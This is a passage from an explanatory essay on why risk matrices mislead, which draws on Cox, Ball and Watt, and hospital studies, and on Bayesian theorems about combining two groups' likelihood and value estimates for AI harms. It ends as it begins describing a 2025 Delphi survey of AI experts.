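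Most people who draw up risk matrices seem not to know the rules. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a review by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel of 30 oil-industry papers that promoted matrices. Most of the papers used colours inconsistently in their matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

If A and B follow the rules and use five equal bands, the two lowest rows cover likelihoods up to 40%. Extinction could then never appear in red at 20%, the median estimate of the concerned group in the 2023 study. Discrimination, even if it were certain, could never appear in red if its severity fell in the two lowest columns. Equal bands are a poor choice for harms that differ so much in size, so neither group should conclude from these results that its main concern is unimportant.

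### Few clear comparisons, and sometimes worse than chance

Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The other pairs are either tied or ranked in an order that may be wrong. On the three-level matrix above, five of the nine cells are green, three are yellow and one is red. If harms are spread evenly over the cells, about 12% of pairs consist of a red and a green harm, and these are the only pairs for which the colours guarantee the right order. In another 43% of pairs, both harms have the same colour, so the colours don't rank them. The remaining 44% include one yellow harm and one of another colour. The colours often rank these pairs correctly, but nobody can tell from the matrix when the order is wrong.

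The figures get worse when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe harms tend to be less likely. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes an example that Cox constructed. In a version of it, each harm's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. The matrix divides each scale into low and high at 0.5. A cell is green if both values are low, yellow if one is high and red if both are high.

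| Likelihood | Severity | Risk | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Yellow |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Green |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Yellow |

Among harms that fit this pattern, all the yellow ones have a risk below 0.125 and all the green ones have a risk above it. Someone who deals with yellow harms before green ones gets the order wrong every time, whereas a coin toss would get it right half the time. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, which he thought might be common. Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018) reproduces his example of a list that mixes rare disasters with frequent minor losses.

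### Whether AI harms follow this pattern

The AI dispute looks like Cox's example. In Sætra and Danaher's tentative table, extinction is unlikely and extremely harmful, while bias is almost certain and less harmful. Two or three illustrative harms are weak evidence about a full list, but there are reasons to expect the same pattern in a longer list. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that risk managers work to make the most serious harms rare. That applies less to AI, where nobody has had decades of practice at preventing catastrophes. Selection probably matters more, because people seldom propose a harm that is too mild and unlikely to be worth arguing about. Leaving out such harms pushes the rest of the list towards a negative correlation between likelihood and severity.

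But a negative correlation alone does not produce Cox's worst case, because the result also depends on where the harms lie within their cells. The earlier example of 100 million wrongful refusals and a 0.1% chance of extinction shows a different failure. If extinction has a severity of 1, the refusals have a severity of 0.00125 at A's trade-off rate and 0.0000125 at B's.

| | Likelihood | Severity | Score on equal bands | Likelihood × severity |
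|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction** | 0.001 (level 1) | 1 (level 5) | 5 | 0.001 |
| **Refusals at A's rate** | 1 (level 5) | 0.00125 (level 1) | 5 | 0.00125 |
| **Refusals at B's rate** | 1 (level 5) | 0.0000125 (level 1) | 5 | 0.0000125 |

The two harms have the same score at both trade-off rates. Their products differ, with the refusals slightly ahead for A and extinction 80 times as great a risk for B. A matrix with equal bands is therefore more uninformative than misleading about these two harms.

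Many organisations use scales on which each level stands for several times as much as the one below. Such scales separate harms of very different sizes, but multiplying their level numbers introduces a new distortion. Suppose each level is a tenfold increase. A harm at likelihood 1 and severity 5 then carries the same risk as one at likelihood 3 and severity 3, or one at likelihood 5 and severity 1, because each step down on one scale offsets a step up on the other. But their scores are 5, 9 and 5. A harm at likelihood 2 and severity 3 carries a tenth of their risk but scores 6, above both the rare catastrophe and the certain but mild harm.

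This distortion ranks both A's and B's main concerns below moderate harms that neither group cares about most. Adding the level numbers instead of multiplying them corrects this, giving 6 for each of the three equal risks and 5 for the smaller one. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* (Jensen, Bird and Nichols, 2022) describes both methods and notes that addition fits tenfold levels, while multiplication assumes roughly even steps.

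Vatanpour and colleagues looked for Cox's worst case in real data on the risks of twelve infections from blood transfusions in Canada between 1987 and 1996. On both scales, each level was roughly ten times the one below it. Likelihood and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), yet the colours put the observed risks in the right order. The matrix still lost a lot of detail, since the risks in its green cells ranged from 0.003 to 3, a factor of 1,000.

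The researchers produced a reversal only by inventing four further infections from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were yellow, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with an observed risk of 3 was green. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in this case. That is mildly reassuring for A and B if they use similar scales. But twelve infections are a small sample, and all of them harm people's health, so the researchers did not have to compare a death with a lost job.

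### False agreement and false disagreement

So far, each harm's place in the matrix has depended on one person's estimates. When two groups fill in the same matrix, the bands can also hide a disagreement or create one. Suppose A and B both give extinction the top severity and use five equal bands for likelihood.

| A's likelihood | B's likelihood | A's score | B's score | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
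| **0.1%** | **19%** | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Agreement |
| **19%** | **21%** | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 | Disagreement |

In the upper row, A's and B's estimates differ by a factor of 190, but their scores are identical. In the lower row, their estimates are nearly the same, but B's score is twice A's. False agreement is more dangerous than false disagreement, because groups with different scores will probably ask why and discover that their estimates are close, while groups with identical scores have no reason to compare estimates.

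The gap within a cell can be even larger when both scales are coarse. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, a 2016 paper on IT security, gives an example using values like those in published standards, in which scenarios with the same score differ in risk by a factor of almost 1,000. In the oil industry, JPT points out, a matrix whose top level starts at $20 million would put a $20 million loss in the same level as BP's roughly $50 billion loss from the Macondo blowout.

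Proposals for AI have the same problem. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests a matrix for general-purpose AI models in which the top severity level could start at one death or $10 million in damage. Its likelihood levels range from below 1% to above 90%. On that matrix, a medical chatbot that will almost certainly kill one patient scores 25, while a 0.9% chance of human extinction, or 72 million expected deaths, scores 5. A and B could not use this scale to compare their main concerns, though it may work for a company looking for faults in a product.

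Better bands reduce these problems but don't remove them. The UK National Risk Register, the government's public assessment of dangers to the country, has used five likelihood levels: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and 25% or more. On this scale, estimates of 0.1% and 19% fall in the first and fourth levels, so the disagreement is visible. Estimates of 24% and 26% would still fall in different levels, though they are only two percentage points apart.

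The choice of bands can also change which harm comes first. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel varied the width of the bands in a matrix and found that small changes could reorder the risks considerably. A convener who has already seen the estimates could therefore choose bands that produce the ranking they prefer. A and B should fix the bands before anyone gives an estimate.

### Differences between assessors

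Cox's results assume that each harm has a known likelihood and severity. In practice, people put the same hazard in different cells. Ball and Watt studied this with hazards from public leisure activities in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices* (2013). According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, Ball and Watt showed students photographs of three public places with unprotected edges, where somebody could fall to their death, and asked them to score the hazards on a 5×5 matrix. The students knew how to use a matrix but had no specific training in judging likelihood or severity.

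Ball and Watt found that assessors' ratings of the same hazard differed vastly, and that the scatter remained high even after lengthy reflection and learning. They attributed this to fundamentally different worldviews and beliefs, along with psychological and social factors that assessors seldom acknowledge. For example, one person may think that visitors who walk up to an edge accept the danger, while another thinks the owner should have built a fence. Neither view is evidence of how often people fall, but either might influence a rating.

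Trained safety officers might agree more than students do, but a drop in a photograph is far easier to judge than the effect of AI on elections or the chance of losing control of AI. Ball and Watt's result also fits the eight-week study of AI forecasters, in which long discussion hardly changed the two groups' estimates. A and B probably won't converge just because they share a table and have time to think.

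Individual ratings vary, so if each group sends only one rater, a difference between the two may reflect those individuals rather than the groups. Each group needs several people to rate the harms separately, so that everyone can compare the gap between the groups with the spread within each.

### Twenty-eight ways to colour one grid

Even assessors who choose the same cell may disagree about what to do next, because organisations give the same cell different colours. Jensen and colleagues report a study in which Kaya, Ward and Clarkson asked 160 hospitals in England for their risk matrices. Of the 100 that replied, 99 used a 5×5 grid with scores from 1 to 25, calculated by multiplying the level numbers, but they coloured the grid in 28 different ways. Of these hospitals, 23 used three colours, 70 used four and six used five.

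The hospitals' matrices differ even though the hospitals do similar work and England's health service has published detailed guidance on risk matrices. A colour usually indicates how urgently staff should act, so choosing where red begins means deciding how much risk to accept. Hospitals can reasonably choose differently, so the differences aren't necessarily mistakes. But readers can't safely compare a red cell in one hospital's report with a red cell in another's.

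A and B are likely to disagree more about acceptable risk than 99 hospitals do. If they leave the colours to whoever designs the spreadsheet, that person will decide for them which risks are acceptable, perhaps without noticing. They could also leave out the colours at first and discuss separately where action should begin.

### What readers understand

A finished matrix has to make sense to officials and members of the public who took no part in the ratings. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments that tested this with 2,699 people in total. The researchers modelled their matrix on the UK National Risk Register, where each likelihood level is five times as high as the one below.

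In the first experiment, 1,426 people answered 18 questions comparing invented flood risks. Some saw one of three matrix designs, and others read the same information in a short paragraph. The average score was 7.6 with the standard matrix and 7.2 with the text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner did significantly better than the text, and its average was only 7.75.

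The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, tested a simpler change. Half saw levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Everyone learned that each level was five times as great as the one before. The average score was 7.6 out of 18 with the ordinary labels and 10.4 with the new ones. Most of the difference remained when the researchers left out questions that people could answer by reading the new labels.

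When levels are labelled 1 to 5, people apparently tend to think of level 4 as twice level 2, but on this scale it is 25 times as high. This mistake would disadvantage B's concerns most on a severity scale and A's most on a likelihood scale. The case for better labels is strong because they add no expense. However, the experiments were limited because people compared no more than two risks at a time, the floods were imaginary, and the questions tested understanding rather than whether anybody made better decisions.

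### The defence of matrices

Many people who use matrices know that the scores are crude but still find the matrices useful for structuring discussion. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management for practitioners, says they keep a workshop on track and promote discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Vatanpour and colleagues also want to keep matrices, provided the results inform decisions without determining them. If discussion is the purpose, a few reversed rankings matter much less.

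This defence needs its own evidence, since a group could also have a good discussion without a matrix. Thomas and his co-authors found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve risk-management decisions. The most relevant support comes from a study of AI design, *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), which put 15 professionals, including designers, data scientists and business strategists, into four teams. Each team imagined working for an education company and assessed six ideas for AI products.

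The participants first rated each idea alone, answering 15 questions about its value, costs, technical problems and possible harms. They could then see where their teammates disagreed, and together they placed the idea on a grid with risk on one axis and benefit on the other. Disagreements were common, but all four teams reached a consensus on every idea. All four put the same two ideas in the high-risk, low-benefit corner: a system that grades teachers, and one that watches pupils' faces during exams for signs of cheating.

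Participants agreed quickly on risk but took longer on benefits because they kept asking who would receive them. An essay-marking system, for instance, would save teachers time, but the school district would pay for it. A grid with a single benefit axis can't record this distinction, but trying to fill it in made people raise the question. The teams rated the teacher-grading system as high-risk even though the teachers it might harm would be neither its users nor its buyers. A would probably welcome that result.

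This is encouraging evidence that structured ratings and discussion can help a mixed team agree, but it is weaker evidence that they would do the same for A and B. The participants came from different professions, but they had not been selected for opposing values and had no real money or reputation at stake. They were also willing to defer to teammates on matters outside their own expertise, which people rarely do when each side doubts the other's motives. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the grid produced the consensus. Some of the consensus may be due to a different tool that participants singled out as especially useful, a card that described each product in the same format: who pays, who uses it, who else it affects and what data it needs.

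Other matrices help by giving their axes more specific meanings. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) designed seven such matrices for early AI projects after studying 774 applications. One compares how well a system has to perform with how well it realistically can. They use it to contrast two fraud detectors. A bank's system can be useful with moderate accuracy because staff review the payments it blocks, while a system that stops people's welfare benefits has to be excellent but has worse data. The matrix gives a team something specific to argue about, the gap between required and likely accuracy. But the researchers placed the cases in it themselves, so how well it works with a divided team is unknown.

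### What numbers would fix

Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices and concludes that people should stop using them. He proposes numerical estimates instead. Assessors give a plausible range for each likelihood and loss, and a computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges. The result is a curve that shows how likely the total loss is to exceed any given amount.

*Notes on Risk Assessment, I* (Rougier, 2016) defines risk as this whole curve and treats a single number, such as the expected loss, as a summary of it. In the refusals example, A counts the harm as equal to 10 million deaths, so the curve for refusals stays at 100% up to 10 million and then drops to zero. The curve for extinction stays at 0.1% up to 8 billion. The groups could easily agree on which risk was greater if one curve were higher throughout. These two cross, so the answer depends on how someone weighs a certain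 harm against a small chance of a much larger one, a choice the matrix hides by scoring both risks at 5.

Rougier's account also implies that multiplying likelihood by severity understates frequent harms, which affects A's harms in particular. The formula works for rare events, when the chance of more than one in the period is small. Suppose one kind of discrimination scandal happens three times a decade on average, at random moments. The chance of at least one in a decade is about 95%, so the formula gives slightly less than one scandal's worth of harm, although the expected number is three. For frequent harms, the groups should multiply the expected number of events by the average harm of each.

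Using numerical estimates instead of bands removes the faults that come from rounding. Estimates of 0.1% and 19% no longer look the same, and 19% and 21% no longer look far apart. Nobody has to choose where the bands fall, and harm Y ranks above harm X. People can also check how much a result depends on an uncertain estimate, which they can't do properly with a score of 10.

A risk matrix can also use numerical probabilities. In *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), Taggart and Wilke of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology develop a method for issuing warnings at several levels from probability forecasts of a hazard's severity, and for evaluating those warnings afterwards. Forecasters can learn a lot from the evaluations because storms are frequent. A and B could learn about fraud or wrongful rejections in the same way, but not about extinction.

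### What numbers would leave

Numerical methods can't correct a poor estimate. The assessors in Ball and Watt's study would probably have disagreed in percentages too, because their differences came from their beliefs, not the grid. Krisper acknowledges that numerical methods can also leave out an important factor. If nobody thinks of a way several AI systems could fail together, it will be missing from both the simulation and the matrix.

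Value judgments also remain when a numerical model replaces the matrix. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) strongly favours numerical models, but he argues that probabilities and outcomes are incomplete without the decision maker's preferences. He imagines an official deciding whether to protect buildings against earthquakes. Engineers and geologists supply a model of the total cost over 20 years. The official then compares the possible costs with a reference point, the cost that would feel like neither a gain nor a loss. With a reference point of 20 in Wall's units, the risk is significant and the official should consider acting. With a reference point above about 27.8, the risk is not significant, although the forecast is the same.

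Some harms are also hard to measure. Rougier treats any measured loss as a stand-in for the harm people care about, much as cholesterol is for health. He suggests that a risk manager first report the recommendation based on measured losses, and then say openly if something unmeasured, such as public outrage, changes it. A could use this second step to account for dignity or justice, as long as B can use it too.

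Even a perfect ranking of harms wouldn't tell the groups how to spend a budget, which Cox regards as another limit of matrices. Suppose A accepts the figures above and ranks the refusals first, at 10 million deaths against 8 million for extinction. If the same grant could prevent either 2% of the refusals, averting harm equal to 200,000 deaths, or 10% of the extinction risk, averting harm equal to 800,000, A would have reason to fund work on extinction despite ranking it lower.

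A and B can still use a matrix to organise their discussion if they write down their estimates first. They should rank the harms from these estimates and use the grid only for display, with its levels labelled by their real size. The grid should also show each group's ratings separately, because a single averaged mark would hide the differences they met to discuss.

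## Combining the groups' ratings into one ranking

A government with one budget may ask A and B for a single list of priorities. The usual method is to average the groups' likelihood ratings, average their severity ratings, and multiply the two averages. In the first example, A scored discrimination at 5 × 4 and B scored it at 5 × 2, which gives a joint score of 5 × 3, or 15. They scored catastrophe at 1 × 5 and 3 × 5, which gives 2 × 5, or 10. Discrimination therefore comes first on the joint list, as it did on A's.

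Averaging the finished scores would also give 15 and 10, because the groups differ on only one factor for each harm. When they differ on both, the two methods can give different results. Suppose A rates election interference 1 × 5, B rates it 5 × 1, and both rate mass surveillance 2 × 3. Each group scores interference at 5 and surveillance at 6, so both rank surveillance first. But averaging the factors first gives interference 3 × 3, or 9, which puts it above surveillance in the joint ranking.

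This breaks what economists call the Pareto principle, the condition that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. It seems that a joint ranking should meet at least this condition.

### A safety rule that both groups want

The same thing happens with exact numbers instead of crude level numbers. Suppose a government considers delaying the automated screening of job applicants until companies have tested it. If untested screening would wrongly reject more than a million people in a year, the delay prevents this, and both groups rate that benefit at 1. If the screening would have been fair, the delay leaves applicants with prejudiced human recruiters for longer. A, which cares a great deal about discrimination, rates this harm at 8, while B rates it at 0.1.

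| | Likelihood of the harm | Cost of a needless delay | Expected value of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 0.9 | 8 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = +0.1 |
| **Group B** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = +0.01 |
| **Averages** | 0.5 | 4.05 | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4.05 ≈ −1.5 |

Both groups want the rule, but it fails by a wide margin when their ratings are averaged. Pairing each group's likelihood estimate with each group's cost estimate shows why.

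| Expected value of the rule | With A's cost (8) | With B's cost (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **With A's likelihood (0.9)** | +0.1 | +0.89 |
| **With B's likelihood (0.1)** | −7.1 | +0.01 |

The combined score of −1.5 is the average of these four numbers. Two of them reflect the groups' own views, and the other two reflect the views of hypothetical people. One of these hypothetical people thinks the harm is unlikely and a needless delay would be terrible, and that person's score of −7.1 makes the average negative.

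The calculation also assumes that A and B measure value in the same units, so that A's 8 is 80 times as bad as B's 0.1. The groups' choices don't show this. If A divided all its values by 8, the benefit would become 0.125 and the cost 1, and A would still want the rule. The averages would then be 0.5625 for the benefit and 0.55 for the cost, and the rule would pass at about +0.006. A shared severity scale with agreed anchors is one way to set the units. Without it, whoever chooses the units may be able to determine the outcome. But changing units doesn't repair the method, because some other rule could produce the original numbers on the new scales, and the averages would reject that rule.

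### Averaging the finished scores

The obvious fix is to calculate each group's expected value separately and then average the results. The rule then scores (0.1 + 0.01) ÷ 2, or +0.055. This method always preserves a shared preference, since an average of positive numbers is positive.

The weakness of the joint assessment is that nobody can say what probability it assigns to the harm. If the benefit arrives in the case where the harm would occur, group A weights it by 0.9 and group B by 0.1, which averages to 0.5. If it arrives in the other case, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, which also average to 0.5. The joint score's weights on the benefit therefore imply that the harm is 50% likely.

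The same calculation applies to the cost. If the cost is attached to the case where the harm would occur, it counts as 0.9 × 8 for A and 0.1 × 0.1 for B, an average of 3.605. If it is attached to the other case, it counts as 0.1 × 8 for A and 0.9 × 0.1 for B, an average of 0.445. The ratio of these averages implies that the harm is 89% likely. A's estimate of the likelihood dominates whenever the cost is at stake because A feels more strongly about the cost. A group could therefore gain influence over a factual question by exaggerating its values.

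*Bayesian group agents and two modes of aggregation* (2003) compares the two procedures and notes that formal results have shown problems with both.

### The impossibility theorems

According to those results, no cleverer formula would solve the problem. The results apply to people who are "Bayesian", meaning that they give each possible state of the world a probability and each outcome a value, and prefer the option with the highest expected value. Here pᵢ stands for person i's probabilities, uᵢ for that person's values, and Eᵢ(f) for the expected value that person gives to an option f. The subscript 0 stands for the group.

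Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied procedures like the usual one, which combine likelihoods without looking at values and values without looking at likelihoods. They assumed that:

- p₀ = F(p₁, …, pₙ) and u₀ = G(u₁, …, uₙ), where F and G can be any formulas, including averages;
- F(p, …, p) = p, so that if everyone gives the same probabilities, the group does too;
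- the group never chooses an option g if everyone prefers an available option f, that is, if Eᵢ(f) > Eᵢ(g) for every i.

They proved that F must then be dictatorial. There is one person i for whom p₀ = pᵢ, whatever the others believe.

Intuitively, F does not depend on values, so one can hold the groups' likelihoods fixed and look for values that make the result clash with a preference both groups share. If the likelihoods are 0.9 and 0.1, any compromise between them will produce such a clash under some set of values, as 0.5 did for the safety rule. The procedure also cannot follow A when A has more at stake and B otherwise, because F would then depend on values.

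Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish (1989) dropped the demand for separate formulas and asked whether two people could have any Bayesian compromise at all. Suppose that p₁ ≠ p₂, and that neither person's values are just the other's in different units or reversed. Suppose also that the group respects every shared strict preference:

- if E₁(f) > E₁(g) and E₂(f) > E₂(g), then E₀(f) > E₀(g).

Then the group's probabilities and values must both be A's or both be B's, so no compromise between the two is possible.

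Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, proves a version for any number of people, and the two-person case takes only a few lines. Respect for shared preferences forces the group's expected value to be a weighted sum, E₀ = aE₁ + bE₂, once everyone counts the status quo as zero. Take any outcome x, and let p be the probability that the harm would occur. An option that brings x only if the harm would occur, and one that brings x only if it wouldn't, give two equations:

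- p₀u₀(x) = a p₁u₁(x) + b p₂u₂(x)
- (1 − p₀)u₀(x) = a(1 − p₁)u₁(x) + b(1 − p₂)u₂(x)

Adding them shows that u₀(x) = a u₁(x) + b u₂(x). Putting this back into the upper equation gives

- a(p₁ − p₀)u₁(x) + b(p₂ − p₀)u₂(x) = 0 for every x.

If the two people's values are not proportional, this can hold for every outcome only if a(p₁ − p₀) and b(p₂ − p₀) are both zero. But p₀ cannot equal both p₁ and p₂, so a or b must be zero, and one person's views have no effect on the ranking. The clash between 50% and 89% is an example of this.

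A slightly stronger condition rules out even the dictator, leaving no solution. The group must also prefer f to g when one person prefers f and the other is indifferent. If the dictator is the indifferent one, the group is indifferent too, which breaks the condition.

The proofs rely on assumptions that may not hold for a real panel. They cover every possible pairing of outcomes with states of the world, while a panel comparing six policies may never encounter a conflict. They also assume that an outcome is equally good or bad whichever state occurs, which is often false. Losing money matters less to someone who is about to die, and a needless delay in hiring would matter less in a world heading for catastrophe.

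*The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* shows that dropping this last assumption altogether removes the paradox. The group can then add up expected values. But nobody can tell a high likelihood from a high value, so the joint ranking no longer contains a likelihood that anyone could check. Seidenfeld and his co-authors tried a middle way in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), letting values vary between states but still requiring them to be identifiable. Even then, two Bayesians can find a compromise only under very restrictive conditions.

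### Whether a shared preference should bind the group

Since the conditions conflict, many theorists would give up one of them, the Pareto principle. Mongin gives the most direct argument for this in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997). He imagines a poor, traditional country whose people all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some hope and expect that the bridge will sweep away a way of life they see as backward. The others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact while bringing a little convenience. An international organisation is willing to pay for the bridge, but Mongin argues that the people's unanimity gives it no case for doing so.

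Mongin argues that an outsider who ranks options for a group needs reasons, and that a preference alone isn't one. The outsider therefore has to rely on the reasons the members give. If the members agree on a ranking but their reasons contradict each other, those reasons support neither that ranking nor the opposite one. Mongin calls such agreement "spurious unanimity".

The screening rule is a milder case than the bridge, because A and B agree that preventing the harm is good and a needless delay is bad. But they hold opposing views of the likelihoods. A supports the rule because it thinks the harm is very likely, and B supports it because it thinks a needless delay would do little damage. Each group rejects the other's reason. An official who learned only that both groups support the rule might conclude that it is probably needed and that a delay would probably do little damage, which would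 make it worth +0.89, much more than either group thinks it is worth.

The agreement is also fragile. A supports the rule only if the harm is more than 89% likely (8 divided by 9), while B supports it above about 9%. If the groups came to share any estimate between those figures, they would disagree about the rule. At 50%, for example, A would value it at −3.5 and B at +0.45. Learning more about each other's evidence could therefore easily end their agreement, which is a good reason to give that agreement little authority.

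But the −1.5 doesn't mean the government should reject the delay. That score depends on an imaginary person's view and on the choice of units, so it is no better a guide than the unanimous support for the delay. The ratings don't settle the matter, and the government should find out whether the harm is closer to 10% or 90% likely before it relies on the score or the unanimity.

Mongin takes the argument further than many people will accept. In another version of the story, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One faction welcomes the first effect and regrets the second, the other feels the reverse, and both support the bridge on balance. Mongin calls this agreement spurious too. By that standard, much ordinary political agreement is spurious, since members of a coalition often pass a law for opposed reasons.

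He leaves room for those coalitions. A preference is different from a decision, and a unanimous vote can make a policy legitimate whatever the voters' reasons. A and B may therefore support a measure together without shared reasons or a joint score. But they can't present their agreement as evidence that the measure is a good one. This matters most when other people bear the consequences. Few would stop two people with opposite beliefs from betting on a horse race, but here the job applicants would live with the result.

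### A weaker condition that permits averaging

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, keep a restricted version of the Pareto principle. In their example, two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both want to fight. If they had similar beliefs, they wouldn't both want to. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue that society can't justify the duel by pointing to the men's agreement, but they don't claim that this proves the duel should not happen.

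They therefore require the group to follow its members only on options whose outcomes have probabilities that everybody accepts, such as bets on a fair coin. If all the members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent too. They proved that this holds exactly when

- p₀ = λ₁p₁ + … + λₙpₙ, with weights that add up to 1, and
- u₀ = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ.

The group's likelihoods are then a weighted combination of its members' likelihoods, and its values are a weighted combination of their values. This is the usual separate averaging, which the wider condition had ruled out. The restricted condition allows the group to reject the safety rule on the basis of these averages, because A and B disagree about how likely the harm is. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had reached a similar view in 1968. Gilboa and colleagues recount that he noticed averaging could overturn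 an expert panel's unanimous advice, and thought the average was right.

The theorem justifies averaging better than habit does, but it doesn't determine the weights. Without further conditions, a weight can even be negative, so that the group favours an outcome less the more one member wants it. A and B would have to negotiate how much each group's likelihoods count, and separately how much each group's values count.

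### Averages and new evidence

Even under the restricted condition, the result can depend on when the panel averages the groups' estimates. In the earlier example, A put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and B at 20%, and both thought the incidents of 2026 were twice as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. A panel could average the two probabilities and then revise the average to account for the incidents, or let each group revise its own probability and then average.

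| | Before the incidents | Revise, then average | Average, then revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary average** | 10.5% | 17.7% | 19.0% |
| **Geometric average** | 4.8% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

With ordinary averages, the answer depends on the order of work. A government that had promised to act at 18% would act or not depending on when the panel met. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, regards this as a failure of rationality, because such a group can't make stable plans and others can exploit it. He proved that, when there are at least three possible states, avoiding it requires a different method if the group is also to respond smoothly to its members and respect shared preferences when everyone agrees on all likelihoods. The group still averages values in the ordinary way, but it combines likelihoods geometrically:

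- p₀(s) is proportional to p₁(s)^β₁ × … × pₙ(s)^βₙ for each state s, with weights βᵢ that add up to 1.

For a yes-or-no question and two groups with equal weight, this means multiplying their odds and taking the square root.

The safety rule still fails under Dietrich's method, because the geometric average of 0.9 and 0.1 is also 0.5 and the combined value is still −1.5. In his own version of the duel, both methods at first reject a fight that both men want, by nearly the same margin (−0.75 and −0.74). The methods disagree only after the men learn that one of them doesn't have a superior weapon after all. The geometric method then narrowly favours the duel, at +0.01, while taking the ordinary average of the men's new likelihoods gives −0.19. Revising the old ordinary average instead would have given about +0.08.

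Geometric averaging has drawbacks of its own. If one group says catastrophe is impossible, the joint likelihood is zero however worried the other group is. Splitting an entry can also change the result. Suppose both groups put catastrophe at 10%, but A gives 9% to an accident and 1% to an attack, while B gives 1% and 9%. The geometric average for catastrophe as a single entry is 10%. If the entry is split in two, each type has a geometric average of 3%, and catastrophe totals 6.25% after everything is rescaled to add up to 100%. An ordinary average would give 10% either way. Dietrich acknowledges this advantage but doubts that it matters much in practice, since a finer list makes people think of new possibilities and change their own estimates anyway.

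Neither kind of average can combine evidence that the groups hold separately. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if two independent safeguards both fail, and each has a 5% chance of failing. A has learned that one has failed, and B has learned that the other has. Each group puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, so both averages are 5%, but the groups' combined knowledge makes it certain. Mongin makes the same point with balls drawn from an urn, and concludes that a group shouldn't always accept even a unanimous judgement of likelihood. The weaker condition of Gilboa and his co-authors doesn't help, because it applies precisely when likelihoods agree. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, call this problem "complementary ignorance", a term from earlier work by Mongin and Pivato. A and B can solve it by exchanging their evidence before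 anyone calculates an average.

Pivato and Tchouante also argue that no single theorem should settle how to combine both likelihoods and values, because the likelihood of a harm is a question of knowledge, while the weight of each person's interests is a question of ethics. They prove separate results for the two, so that a choice about one doesn't dictate the other. For A and B, this means that a good forecasting record is a reason to give more weight to someone's likelihoods but not to their values.

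### When a single score is defensible

A combined score is well justified when the groups disagree only about how likely the harms are or only about the values they assign to them. If they agree on likelihoods after exchanging evidence, they can average their values, provided they have agreed on units and weights. If they agree on values, they can take an ordinary average of their likelihoods. In both cases, the result never reverses a preference that all the groups share. Engineers estimating the chance of a crash usually disagree only about likelihoods, which may be why people who disagree about both trust averaging more than they should.

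When the groups differ on both likelihoods and values, they can test a proposed measure with the four-way table used for the safety rule. If the measure has a positive value in all four cells, its combined score will be positive under any ordinary weighted averages of the likelihoods and of the values, because that score is a weighted average of the cells. The groups can then report a single verdict without arguing about whose view should count for more. For example, if A also put the harm of a needless delay at 0.1, the table would contain only +0.89 and +0.01, and the delay would pass at any weights. The groups can test the order of two harms in the same way, using the difference between the two harms' scores in each cell.

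If the signs in the table differ, as they do for the safety rule, a report should show the groups' ratings side by side, with each group's likelihood, its values and the likelihood at which it would change its mind (here 89% for A and 9% for B). Those two thresholds are more useful to an official than −1.5 or +0.055, because they show which finding would turn the agreement into a dispute. Some methods are designed to keep ratings separate from the start.

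An official who has to decide before the evidence arrives can choose a likelihood and a set of weights and defend them in public. The resulting score is the official's own judgement, informed by both groups, and shouldn't be published under the groups' names.

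## A large trial: 272 experts rate 24 AI harms

In the autumn of 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 harms, and ranked the harms from their answers (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The researchers used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to well-known experts, and sharing reasons helps people notice when they disagree only because they read a question differently. A and B could use both features. The team wanted to rank harms rather than reconcile two camps, but its study shows how a large, mixed panel rates harms on one severity scale.

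### The panel and the questions

To qualify, people needed two years' work in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team wrote to people in its database, asked them to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and opened a public form for volunteers. It invited 826 people from the database or on a colleague's nomination, and 163 of them completed the survey. The final panel came from 37 countries.

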